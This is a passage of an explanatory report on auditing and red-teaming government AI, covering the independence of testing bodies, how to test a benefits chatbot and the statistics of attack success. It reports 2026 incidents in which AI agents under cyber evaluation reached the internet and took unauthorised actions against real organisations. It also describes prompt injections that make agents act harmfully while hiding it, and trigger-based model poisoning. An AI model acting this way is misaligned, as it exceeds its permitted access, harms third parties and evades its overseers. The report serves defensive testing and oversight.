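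The article also describes a quarrel inside the administration over who should control model testing, and some of the sources may have been on the losing side. That is a reason to be cautious about their motives, but a weaker reason to doubt that someone gave the instruction, because several people would have known about it.

### When did publication stop?

NIST's website shows that two press claims about CAISI's publishing are too simple. Transformer wrote in July that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

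NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on July 17, over a month after the reported halt. It gives mixed findings on the Chinese model's safeguards. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later, and NIST updated that page on August 12. It covers another Chinese model, which the two institutes tested together. Public information doesn't show whether the June instruction allowed exceptions, officials relaxed it within weeks, or the newspaper's sources overstated it.

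Khanna's complaint, in a letter dated August 13, is narrower than the press accounts. He objects that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer include findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration's AI Action Plan directed the centre to study those subjects and publish "as appropriate". The summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment fits his complaint, because it covers capabilities, safeguards and security but not censorship. But he also asks why CAISI "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports", although the same letter cites one that it published in July.

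No model assessments turn up after August 12. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the NIST page for the centre under its new name, still lists the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news. A NIST news listing includes later guidance from the renamed centre on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation. But the listing omits the GLM-5.2 assessment, so it may also omit others. Most likely, a reported halt in June was followed by two assessments of Chinese models in July, then no new assessment of a named model between mid-August and the Associated Press story, though some guidance still appeared.

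Publishing only some evaluations makes the missing ones hard to interpret. A reader who learns that a Chinese model's safeguards let it help with cyberattacks can't tell whether the lack of a similar report on an American model reflects a good result, a confidentiality agreement or an order from senior officials. The June instruction can't fully explain the lack of American reports, since the evaluation CAISI published in April was also of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.

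### A new name and new supervisors

Renaming an auditor is poor evidence that it has lost its independence. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role stayed more or less the same after the change. It has since become CAISSI, probably because the President ordered federal agencies in September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

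The centre's duties are better evidence. CAISI is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI systems that may pose national security risks. It is also to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government and to help protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Those last two duties give it some reason to regret finding that an American model is easy to attack.

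On October 12, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a story from The Information, which cited an unnamed White House official as saying that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report there to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. A Commerce official added that the Commerce Secretary had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. Burns left around that time.

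The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the continuing conversations and wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. Critics told the AP that the arrangement might lead officials to alter or mute findings in deference to the tech industry. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

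The two accounts are compatible and rely on different sources, so the general direction of the change seems fairly well supported, but the exact reporting line does not. Neither story gives an example of the White House changing a finding.

CAISI is hardly independent by the five questions, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The administration can replace its head within days. Congress gives it $10 million a year; Transformer's figure of about $15 million includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The White House and the department set many of its targets, and developers decide how much access it gets. Officials above it can evidently remove its web pages and probably decide what it publishes.

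People outside the administration have had trouble finding out more. Khanna set a September 1 deadline for answers. In October, House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) quoted Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complaining that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Both lawmakers belong to the minority party, which normally can't issue subpoenas on its own. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office also declined to hand over key documents about the voluntary testing scheme, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

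### The British institute

AISI would do badly on the five questions too. It sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers could cut its budget. It is also close to the centre of government. According to Transformer, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

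Yet AISI has kept publishing, including the joint assessment of Kimi K3, even though it too changed its name in 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". The five questions identify who *could* stop an auditor, but those people may choose not to. AISI's budget, which the Associated Press puts at about eight times CAISI's, may help explain the difference, as may the respect AISI has won from developers. But its freedom depends on custom, which a new minister could abandon without asking Parliament.

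AISI's independence has also been tested less severely, because most of its published findings concern companies' models and seldom embarrass the department that pays for them. A report that the department's own chatbot gives away personal data would be stronger evidence of independence.

### The dismissal of inspectors general

Unlike AISI and CAISI, inspectors general have a statutory basis. Since 2022, the statute has required the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed, case-specific explanation before removing one. On January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, effective immediately, citing changing priorities.

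Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that the President had broken the law. But she refused to reinstate them, reasoning that he could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

The law therefore protects the removal procedure, not the job itself. The procedure still helps, because a President who follows it has to give reasons while the inspector general is in post, which allows Congress time to object and the inspector general time to finish a report. In January 2025 Congress got neither the notice nor the reasons in time. The offices kept their staff and legal powers, so audits could continue. But anyone who took over knew they could be removed the same way, and nobody can measure how many awkward audits that discourages.

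The head of the GAO, the Comptroller General, is much harder to remove. He or she serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early, by impeachment or by a joint resolution on grounds listed in law. Transformer argues that the proposal to write CAISSI's role into law would help insulate the centre from political influence. It would also make the centre harder to abolish. But unless the law also protected the right to publish and the director, as it does the Comptroller General, most of what happened in 2026 could happen again.

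### The cuts at the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to save money, but left its legal powers unchanged. Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) puts the resulting cuts at about 74% of the office's staff and nearly 80% of its budget.

An office that small can still demand any record, but it has far fewer people to read records or watch tests. The cut saved roughly $300 million a year, and the department later proposed a budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027. An organisation may well have good reasons to trim an oversight office, but here the person whose programmes the office judges decided how much money it had to judge them. That is the restriction on funds that the Yellow Book warns about. In June 2026 the GAO warned that the Pentagon's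 push to field weapons faster would outpace the office's ability to catch problems before the weapons reached troops.

By August 2026 the office had taken its reports offline, including ones that had been public for years, and only people with a Defense Department identity card could read them. Army Times notes that the law requires the office to post its annual reports online. A defence official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into profiles of American military weaknesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that publication helps make sure the department fixes critical deficiencies before they hurt service members.

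### Do embedded teams learn more?

Independent testers can have less access to a system, which is a reasonable argument for keeping testers close to the decision-makers. An outsider who checks only whether an AI agent that reviews grants approved the right application may miss that it opened a stranger's file along the way. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, similarly told the Associated Press that an agent can book the correct flight even though it made a huge mistake in the process. Testers can catch such mistakes only if someone lets them see the intermediate steps.

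The Kimi K3 assessment shows how access can limit what auditors test. AISI and CAISI tested the American closed models, which their developers do not release for download, with system-level safeguards switched off. They could run only a selection of tests on Kimi K3 because of how its developer hosted it. They based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and that estimate had a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

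Closeness to the White House can also bring influence. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced it offline, and that the results apparently had little effect on the decision. An unnamed White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department justified moving the three officials. Others told the Associated Press that being nearer the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

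But embedding testers can provide access and early warning without letting the White House control what they publish. An inspector general works inside an agency, sees nearly all its records and still publishes without its permission. The Pentagon's test director's office was designed similarly. A testing team could brief the White House first and keep a legal right to publish afterwards, with a delay for any vulnerability that hasn't been fixed.

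The two are harder to separate in practice. Where access is voluntary, the party that grants it can bargain over the report, and a developer that dislikes one assessment can refuse the next test. Dismissals and budget cuts can also silence a team that still has the right to publish. Auditors who share an office with the people they audit for years also tend to become friends with them. The Mexico Declaration tells audit institutions to make sure that their staff do not grow too close to those they audit. An embedded team would find this hard to follow, though rotating its members would help.

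For the grant agent, one workable arrangement would be for testers to work inside the agency with full access to its logs, but be paid from someone else's budget. They would send their report to the agency and a legislative committee on the same day. The agency could ask them to hold back the wording of an attack until it had a fix, but could not stop them from publishing that the attack worked.

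## What should be tested, and how much can a test prove?

Suppose a benefits agency runs a chatbot that answers claimants' questions, reads the documents they upload, looks up their records and writes a summary for the caseworker who decides the claim. The agency bought the underlying language model from a developer, whose testers tried hard to make the model reveal personal data and failed. This doesn't show that the chatbot is safe, because the developer tested only one layer of a service that has at least six, and any of them can harm a claimant.

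### Six layers of one chatbot

The *model* takes in text and produces text. Testing it alone can show whether jailbreaks work on it, whether it invents rules, or whether it gives worse answers in Polish than in English.

The *application* is the software around the model. It handles logins, adds the agency's standing instructions and keeps track of the conversation. If it fails to clear the conversation when someone logs out of a library computer, the next person could ask "what did I tell you about my rent?" and get an answer based on what the previous user said. The fault would be in the application rather than the model, because the application passed both people's messages to the model as one conversation.

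The chatbot also relies on *data and documents*. If the agency raised its savings limit this year but left last year's rules in the chatbot's files, the chatbot will tell some people who qualify that they don't. An uploaded letter could contain a prompt injection. Someone who tests only the model won't see the old rules or the letter.

*Tools* let the chatbot act. Suppose its lookup tool opens any claim whose number it receives, without checking who is logged in. A claimant who gets the model to look up a neighbour's claim number then sees the neighbour's record. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on a public attack competition, shows a similar failure, in which a user got an AI assistant to open and disclose another patient's medical records. Training the model to refuse such requests makes this rarer, but a check inside the tool stops it even when the model complies.

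Staff can catch the chatbot's errors or pass them on. A caseworker with forty claims to decide in a day may read "no medical evidence supplied" in the chatbot's summary and never open the file that contains the evidence. Testers can plant errors in the summaries of invented claims and count how many the caseworkers notice.

The *appeal process* is the claimant's last chance, but an appeal will probably fail if the appeals officer relies on the same faulty summary. Testers could appeal some of the invented claims to see whether anyone corrects the error and how long that takes.

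Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start even earlier, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all before anyone builds a system. Auditors usually arrive too late for that, but they can ask for evidence that the agency considered the question. If an audit can't cover everything, the tools and the staff seem like the best places to start, because that is where the system's errors lead to bad decisions.

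### Attackers, and failures that need none

Different attackers can reach different layers of the chatbot. An *outsider* without an account can use the public page or plant text somewhere the chatbot will read it. A *claimant* has a real account, can upload documents and may gain money from a successful attack. An *insider*, such as a caseworker or the integrator's administrator, may be able to change the standing instructions or tell a friend which answers attract scrutiny. Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI experts fail to consider insiders.

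A *hostile supplier* could tamper with the model before the agency buys it. A brief by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, lists such sabotage during training, known as model poisoning, as one of three major challenges to the security of AI agents. It is hard to detect by questioning the model, because the supplier could make the bad behaviour appear only after a rare phrase that no tester would think to try.

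Many failures involve no attacker. The chatbot can quote last year's savings limit or misunderstand a claimant who writes in Somali. Finding these flaws takes ordinary questions from many sorts of people, and someone who knows the right answers. Majumdar and colleagues also report that most testing covers only English, so an audit team of only skilled English-speaking hackers could miss the failures that affect the most claimants.

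### What each level of access allows

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of black-box access. Testers may see only the model's final output, or they may also see the probabilities the model gave to different outputs, which can show whether a failed attack came close. White-box testers can also calculate how a change to the input would affect the output.

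White-box access to a government system should include the tools' permissions and the logs, which show any records the chatbot opened. A tester who can read the lookup tool's code might spot the missing check in minutes, while a black-box tester might spend a week on the chatbot without asking for a neighbour's record in a way that exposes the flaw, and would report no problem.

Insiders and suppliers can often see a system's code, so a white-box finding can be realistic. Nasr and colleagues also note that security researchers normally assume an attacker knows the system's design. An agency may still object that real attackers can't see the code, and this objection has some merit when deciding what to fix first. A report should therefore state how much access each finding required, so that readers can distinguish a flaw that any claimant could exploit from one that only an administrator could.

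### Rules of engagement

The agency and the testers must next agree on whether to attack a copy of the chatbot or the live service. On a copy, testers can try destructive attacks without stopping anyone's payments. But a copy has no caseworkers, and it may differ from the live chatbot in other ways, such as using this year's savings limit while the live one still uses last year's. A sensible compromise is to do most of the attacking on the copy, then confirm the important findings on the live service with a few harmless attempts from test accounts.

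Test accounts also avoid most of the problems with personal data. If testers log in as one invented claimant and get the chatbot to open another invented claimant's record, they have proved the flaw without reading anyone's medical history. If they come across a real record by accident, the rules should require them to stop, keep only what they need to prove the flaw, and inform the agency.

Hired testers, like uninvited researchers, need permission from any other company whose systems they attack, such as the model's developer or a cloud company that stores the uploaded documents.

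Finally, the rules need *stop conditions*, the events that pause or end the test. Obvious ones are a change to a real payment, a slowdown in the live service, and any connection from the test system to an unapproved address. The rules should also name someone with the authority and technical means to halt the test at any hour.

### The 2026 escapes

Three organisations that had been testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks disclosed containment failures within about two weeks in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days later, reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access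 to the systems of three organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that were affected, or about one in 23,500. An organisation could run thousands of tests without seeing a failure that rare.

Britain's institute, AISI, then found a much higher rate in its own work. On July 28, it noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It concluded that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, 17 of the 19 actions came from runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so they had not broken out of anything. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, says that the attempts failed and that, as far as the institute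 knows, they caused no real-world harm.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had started three days earlier, on July 25. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the company began looking only on July 23, after OpenAI's announcement, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. A stop condition works only if it is monitored, so a test plan should include live monitoring, with automatic cut-offs for nights and weekends.

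Testers also can't count on an agent to stop on its own when it reaches a real target. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three Claude models involved each behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real. Network controls that block every unapproved address are safer than telling the agent to stay within bounds. Testers should also wipe the environment between runs, since Scientific American reports that some of AISI's agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

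Testers also have a scientific reason to restrict internet access. CAISI found cases in which agents solved a cybersecurity exercise by finding its answer online, so their results overstated the skill they had shown.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures were a stunt to advertise powerful products. AISI's report makes this less likely, because AISI sells no models and had reason to be embarrassed. An audit of a benefits chatbot is less dangerous than these tests, since nobody would ask the chatbot to hack anything. But auditors may use AI agents to generate the attacks, and the chatbot may be able to send letters or change records. The audit plan should therefore include containment from the start, such as a mail system that delivers nothing outside the test.

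### From threat model to retest

A test starts with a *threat model*, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can already reach. For the benefits chatbot, the attacker might be a claimant with an ordinary account who wants to see someone else's record. Before they begin, the testers also decide what counts as a successful attack. They could count any attack that makes the chatbot include a detail from another person's record in its answer, or any attack that makes it open the record at all. The second definition is better because it also catches cases where the chatbot opens the record but doesn't mention it.

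Next, the testers ask ordinary questions to learn how the chatbot normally behaves before attacking it. When an attack works, they repeat it to measure how often it works, and trace it to the layer of the system that allowed it. If they find in the logs that the lookup tool never checks who is asking, the integrator has to fix it. The testers also record the model's version and settings, because nobody could repeat the test without them.

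After the flaw is repaired, or mitigated by a step such as switching off the lookup tool, the testers retest the system. One failed attack proves little. If the original attack worked half the time, it has a 50% chance of failing once even if nobody fixed anything, but only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. The testers should also try variations on the attack, because a hurried repair may block only the exact wording in their report. They should repeat the ordinary questions too, because the repair may have introduced a new flaw, such as making the chatbot refuse to discuss anyone's record, including the claimant's own.

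NIST published a draft of a general framework for designing tests, called TEVV-Athlon, and took comments on it until October 6, 2026. UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, describes it as a four-stage method for designing assessments around a particular system's risks and objectives. In September, NIST also published a manual for planning evaluations like its ARIA pilot.

### Experts, software and crowds

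Experts can study how a system works and design attacks for it, but they are expensive and tend to miss the same things. Automated tools can repeat thousands of attacks after every update, though Nasr and colleagues found that skilled humans are still routinely better at finding new ones. Crowds bring a wider range of languages and experience, but their skill and effort vary a lot.

The ARIA pilot included a crowd test open to any adult living in the United States, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports that 457 people enrolled. In September and October 2024 they attacked three language models in three scenarios, trying to make a television guide reveal plots, a meal planner give harmful advice about food, and a travel adviser state falsehoods. The pilot's official report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), instead reports seven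 applications from five organisations. The counts may differ because several applications can share a model.

NIST chose these mild scenarios as substitutes for serious ones. The television plots, for example, stood in for private or dangerous information. This let members of the public attack freely without seeing anything harmful. But developers probably train their models much harder to protect medical records than to protect television plots, so success with one is weak evidence of success with the other.

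The pilot also showed how hard it can be to decide whether an attack worked. Assessors judged whether an application had broken its rules. In one set of annotations, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell in the remaining 111 cases (15%). These figures cover ordinary use as well as attacks, so they aren't attack success rates. A smaller set that NIST describes as calibrated has 49 yes answers, 218 no and none undecided, so agreeing on standards may help. Judging whether a chatbot gave misleading advice about disability benefits would probably be harder than spotting a spoiler.

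### The agent competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger crowd test of indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack in which the benefits chatbot reads a malicious letter. The security company Gray Swan hosted the three-week competition, which had a $40,000 prize pool, and AISI and several AI developers sponsored it. CAISI helped with the methods of analysis, as it explains in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

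The 464 participants attacked agents running on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or shopping services, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. The attacker controlled one item that the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. This concealment matters for public services because a claimant or caseworker will normally see only that answer.

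Every model failed at least once. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer. These models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, says that the competition is now held repeatedly, most recently in August 2026.

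The success rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and submit it for judging only if it seemed promising. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The published results count every attempt, which gives a success rate of 3.2%, but counting only submissions would give 12.8%. An agency comparing two vendors' figures would need to know which definition each used.

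An average can also hide a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its score. The average is little reassurance to an agency whose chatbot resembles one of those 13. Results also depend on the application around the model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9% of the time when it used tools and 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen.

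Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single round of attack, because participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the bound seems too low, because the rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and an expert with the same information could well do better than the average.

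Some of the paper's authors worked for companies whose models were tested, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder to favour or target a particular company. Still, an agency choosing a model would be wise to check whether independent tests agree.

### The arithmetic of attack success

Suppose testers attack the benefits chatbot 300 times and fail every time. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failed attempts, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures.

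Attackers can try more than once, so they may succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that chance is 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
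| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

A chatbot that passed 300 tests without a failure could still be more likely than not to fail at least once against someone who tries 100 times. Limiting how often one account can try and alerting staff to repeated failures both help. But neither measure replaces fixing the lookup tool if a single successful attack could expose every claimant's record.

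These calculations assume that attackers learn nothing from one attempt that would help with the next. Real attackers read the refusal, work out what caused it and change the attack, so their chance of success can rise as they go. The 300 failures are then evidence only about the attacks the testers happened to try, and the 1% limit doesn't apply to an attacker who thinks of something else.

Attacks designed for a particular target can work far more often than existing ones. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI staff tested agents that ran on a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time. They then worked with red teamers from AISI to design attacks for that model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models,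 most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to the defences, they broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

Repeated attacks can also succeed less often than they would if the attempts were independent. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times on a group of five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, nearly every attack would have succeeded at least once. Some attacks probably worked nearly every time and others almost never, so repeating them made less difference than the average implied. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately. A low success rate for stealing a large number of files may matter more than a high one for sending a harmless email.

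The simple calculation works better for flaws that need no attacker, because claimants with ordinary questions aren't adapting to defeat the chatbot. If testers check 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no wrong advice, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But that rate is an average over all claimants. If 2% of them are deaf people who write in a way that the chatbot tends to misread, a random sample of 300 would contain about six. Even if the chatbot answered all six correctly, its error rate for that group could plausibly be as high as 39%. To learn anything useful about small groups, testers have to recruit enough people from each.

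### Is red teaming security theatre?

Some researchers suspect that red teaming can reassure people without making them safer. Feffer and colleagues raise this concern in the title of a 2024 paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* Because "red teaming" covers so many practices, an agency could hire friendly testers for an afternoon, limit them to the underlying model and announce that its chatbot had "passed red teaming".

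CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but can't prove that it has none, and that people often treat the result as a guarantee. A report that finds no weaknesses can also go out of date as soon as the developer updates the model.

But the same asymmetry makes a successful attack very good evidence. If testers log in as one invented claimant and open another's record, they have shown that the flaw exists, regardless of definitions or sample size. A clean result can also be informative when there is a comparison. CSET suggests running the same attacks on a version of the model without safeguards. If the attacks fail there too, they were probably too weak to be much of a test of the safeguards.

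Singh and colleagues also object that public red-team events invite people to find faults in finished systems but give them no say in systems still under development. Better testing can't fully answer this objection. Claimants might show that the benefits chatbot misreads their letters without ever getting to ask whether the agency should have hired more caseworkers instead. Testing the staff and the appeal process too would still leave out the question of whether to have a chatbot at all.

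The best way to tell a serious exercise from a performance is probably to look at what the organisation does afterwards. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is merely performative unless the organisation tracks each problem, fixes those that matter and checks that the fixes haven't caused new ones. For the benefits chatbot, a legislator could ask how many attempts the testers made on each layer and what access they had, then ask to see the retests.

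## What have tests of government AI systems found?

Few published studies of government AI would answer that legislator's questions. Of seven well-known ones, only the Pentagon's test of medical chatbots had people try to make the models misbehave, and officials released little more than a count of the testers' findings. In three others, auditors checked rules and records. In the remaining three, reporters or scientists measured how a system behaved in ordinary use.

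### The Pentagon's test of medical chatbots

On January 2, 2025, the US Defense Department announced that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had looked for faults in three popular language models. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sponsored the exercise, and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises tests of AI, ran it. The participants tested the models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot, two uses the department was considering. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* reports that the participants were volunteers from the military health system and used fictional cases instead of real patients' records.

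Officials counted over 800 "findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to the announcement reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. They did not define a finding, so if three doctors each noticed that a model had left a drug allergy out of a summary, that might count as one finding or three. The word "potential" suggests that at least some were still unconfirmed, and since the total includes biases, a finding was probably closer to a suspected flaw than to a vulnerability. The total is about four per participant, which is weak evidence of how dangerous the models were.

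The department also didn't publish the number of attempts, so outsiders can't calculate an attack success rate. It gave no breakdown by model, use or severity, and didn't say whether anyone had fixed a problem and tested again. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases related to demographics, but gave no example. The biases could vary widely in severity. For example, a model that plays down chest pain in women's notes could delay treatment, while one that addresses older patients awkwardly probably wouldn't.

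The spokesperson said that the organisers had masked the models' identities to prevent bias and keep the data anonymous during the evaluation. That is a good reason to hide the names from participants, but it doesn't explain why the public couldn't learn them afterwards. The organisers of the agent competition also masked the models' identities, but then published a result for each model.

Some of the secrecy is easier to defend, because the department planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors, and a vendor who had seen the questions could train a model to pass. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* quotes Matthew Johnson, who led the project for the Pentagon, describing it as a way of "generating a mass of testing data". But publishing the number of serious errors each model made in each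 job would not have helped vendors train their models to pass.

The full study was apparently still unpublished ten months later. In November 2025, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) called it "yet-unpublished" after Microsoft's Copilot cited it while suggesting uses for AI in military medicine. The Pentagon had also promised a playbook to help its other offices run similar tests. It said the two uses would follow the White House's risk rules if those rules covered them once they were in service. The White House replaced the rules three months after the Pentagon's statement.

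The exercise was an attack, or at least a determined search for faults, but it was hardly an adversarial audit, because its sponsor was also trying to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI and outsiders could not check the number they were given.

### Reviews of rules and records

Two American inspectors general reported in 2026 on how their departments governed AI. The first was at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former members of the armed forces. VA staff may enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that VA had no way to measure how widely clinicians used the tools.

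The inspectors looked instead at an app in which staff shared prompts, the instructions they give the tools. Of the 135 prompts there, 79 (59%) were clinical: 56 for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes. This shows that staff were using general-purpose tools for medical work. The clinical share of all use may not be 59%, though, because people who share prompts may be unusually keen.

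VA had not designated either tool as high-impact, so it did not apply the minimum safeguards in M-25-21, such as testing before deployment and monitoring for harm afterward. It had designated a third tool as high-impact: Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the notes. A clinician with a transcript of an appointment could get much the same note from VA GPT, which lacked those safeguards.

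VA's leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and put the responsibility on users. One told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This position had some basis in policy, since M-25-21 directs agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, but the inspectors had the better argument. They pointed out that a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool writes new text, which can end up in a patient's record.

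The inspectors also searched the system in which staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This is very weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the system had no category for AI and VA could not tell which records AI had helped to write. A nurse who reports a wrong dose may not know that a chat tool put it in the notes.

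The review did not measure how often VA's own tools made errors. The inspectors cited an outside study of AI-written clinical documents, which found a 1.5% rate of invented content, with 44% of those errors judged serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. VA's rate could be higher or lower, depending on the model and how well clinicians write prompts.

The inspectors read policies, internal messages and minutes, and interviewed leaders. They used Copilot Chat to help review the interview transcripts and other material, then checked its output against the originals. An adversarial audit would have tested the tools on clinical work. For example, testers could have entered 300 invented appointments, each mentioning an allergy, and counted the notes that left the allergy out. They could also have hidden an instruction in a referral letter to see whether the tool followed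 it. This second test is more important now because VA has since reported that Copilot Chat can search the web, where it can read text written by strangers.

The review had some effect before it was finished. In January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General issued an early warning that VA's health service had no formal process to report, track and respond to safety problems with these tools. VA's AI leaders then gave the department's patient-safety centre a seat on a committee that assesses AI, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. The department's health chief accepted two of the final report's three recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the third, to define the permitted clinical uses and say who oversees them. The office listed all three as open when it published the report that June.

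In the second review, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General found that 73 of the department's 82 working AI uses had gone into operation without an *authorisation to operate*. Such an authorisation is a senior official's decision to let a system run after reviewing its security and accepting the remaining risk. Two of the nine authorised uses lacked required paperwork.

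For these 73 uses, about nine in ten, no senior official had formally decided that the risk was acceptable. The figure is not a count of successful attacks. Some of the uses may be secure, and some may run on cloud services that have passed a separate government security review. An authorisation also would not prove that a chatbot can resist prompt injection.

The 82 uses come from the department's 2024 inventory, which relied on the people in charge of each use to report it. The inspectors could not verify that the list was complete. They also asked for the department's analysis of eight uses whose descriptions suggested high-impact AI, but the department had not carried out or documented the required reviews. It had appointed a Chief AI Officer and published a strategy, as M-25-21 requires, but had not written a policy on generative AI or put the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI in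 place by the April 2026 deadline. The inspectors blamed a decision to prioritize AI adoption over security and governance.

USDA accepted all four recommendations and set itself deadlines in 2026:

- June 30 for a checklist to catch AI in new purchases;
- September 30 for a rule requiring an impact assessment of every AI use;
- December 31 for revised policies and a process to assess risks before AI goes onto its network.

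It was also considering hiring a third party to test and validate AI products, possibly with attacks, but as of March 2026 it had set no date.

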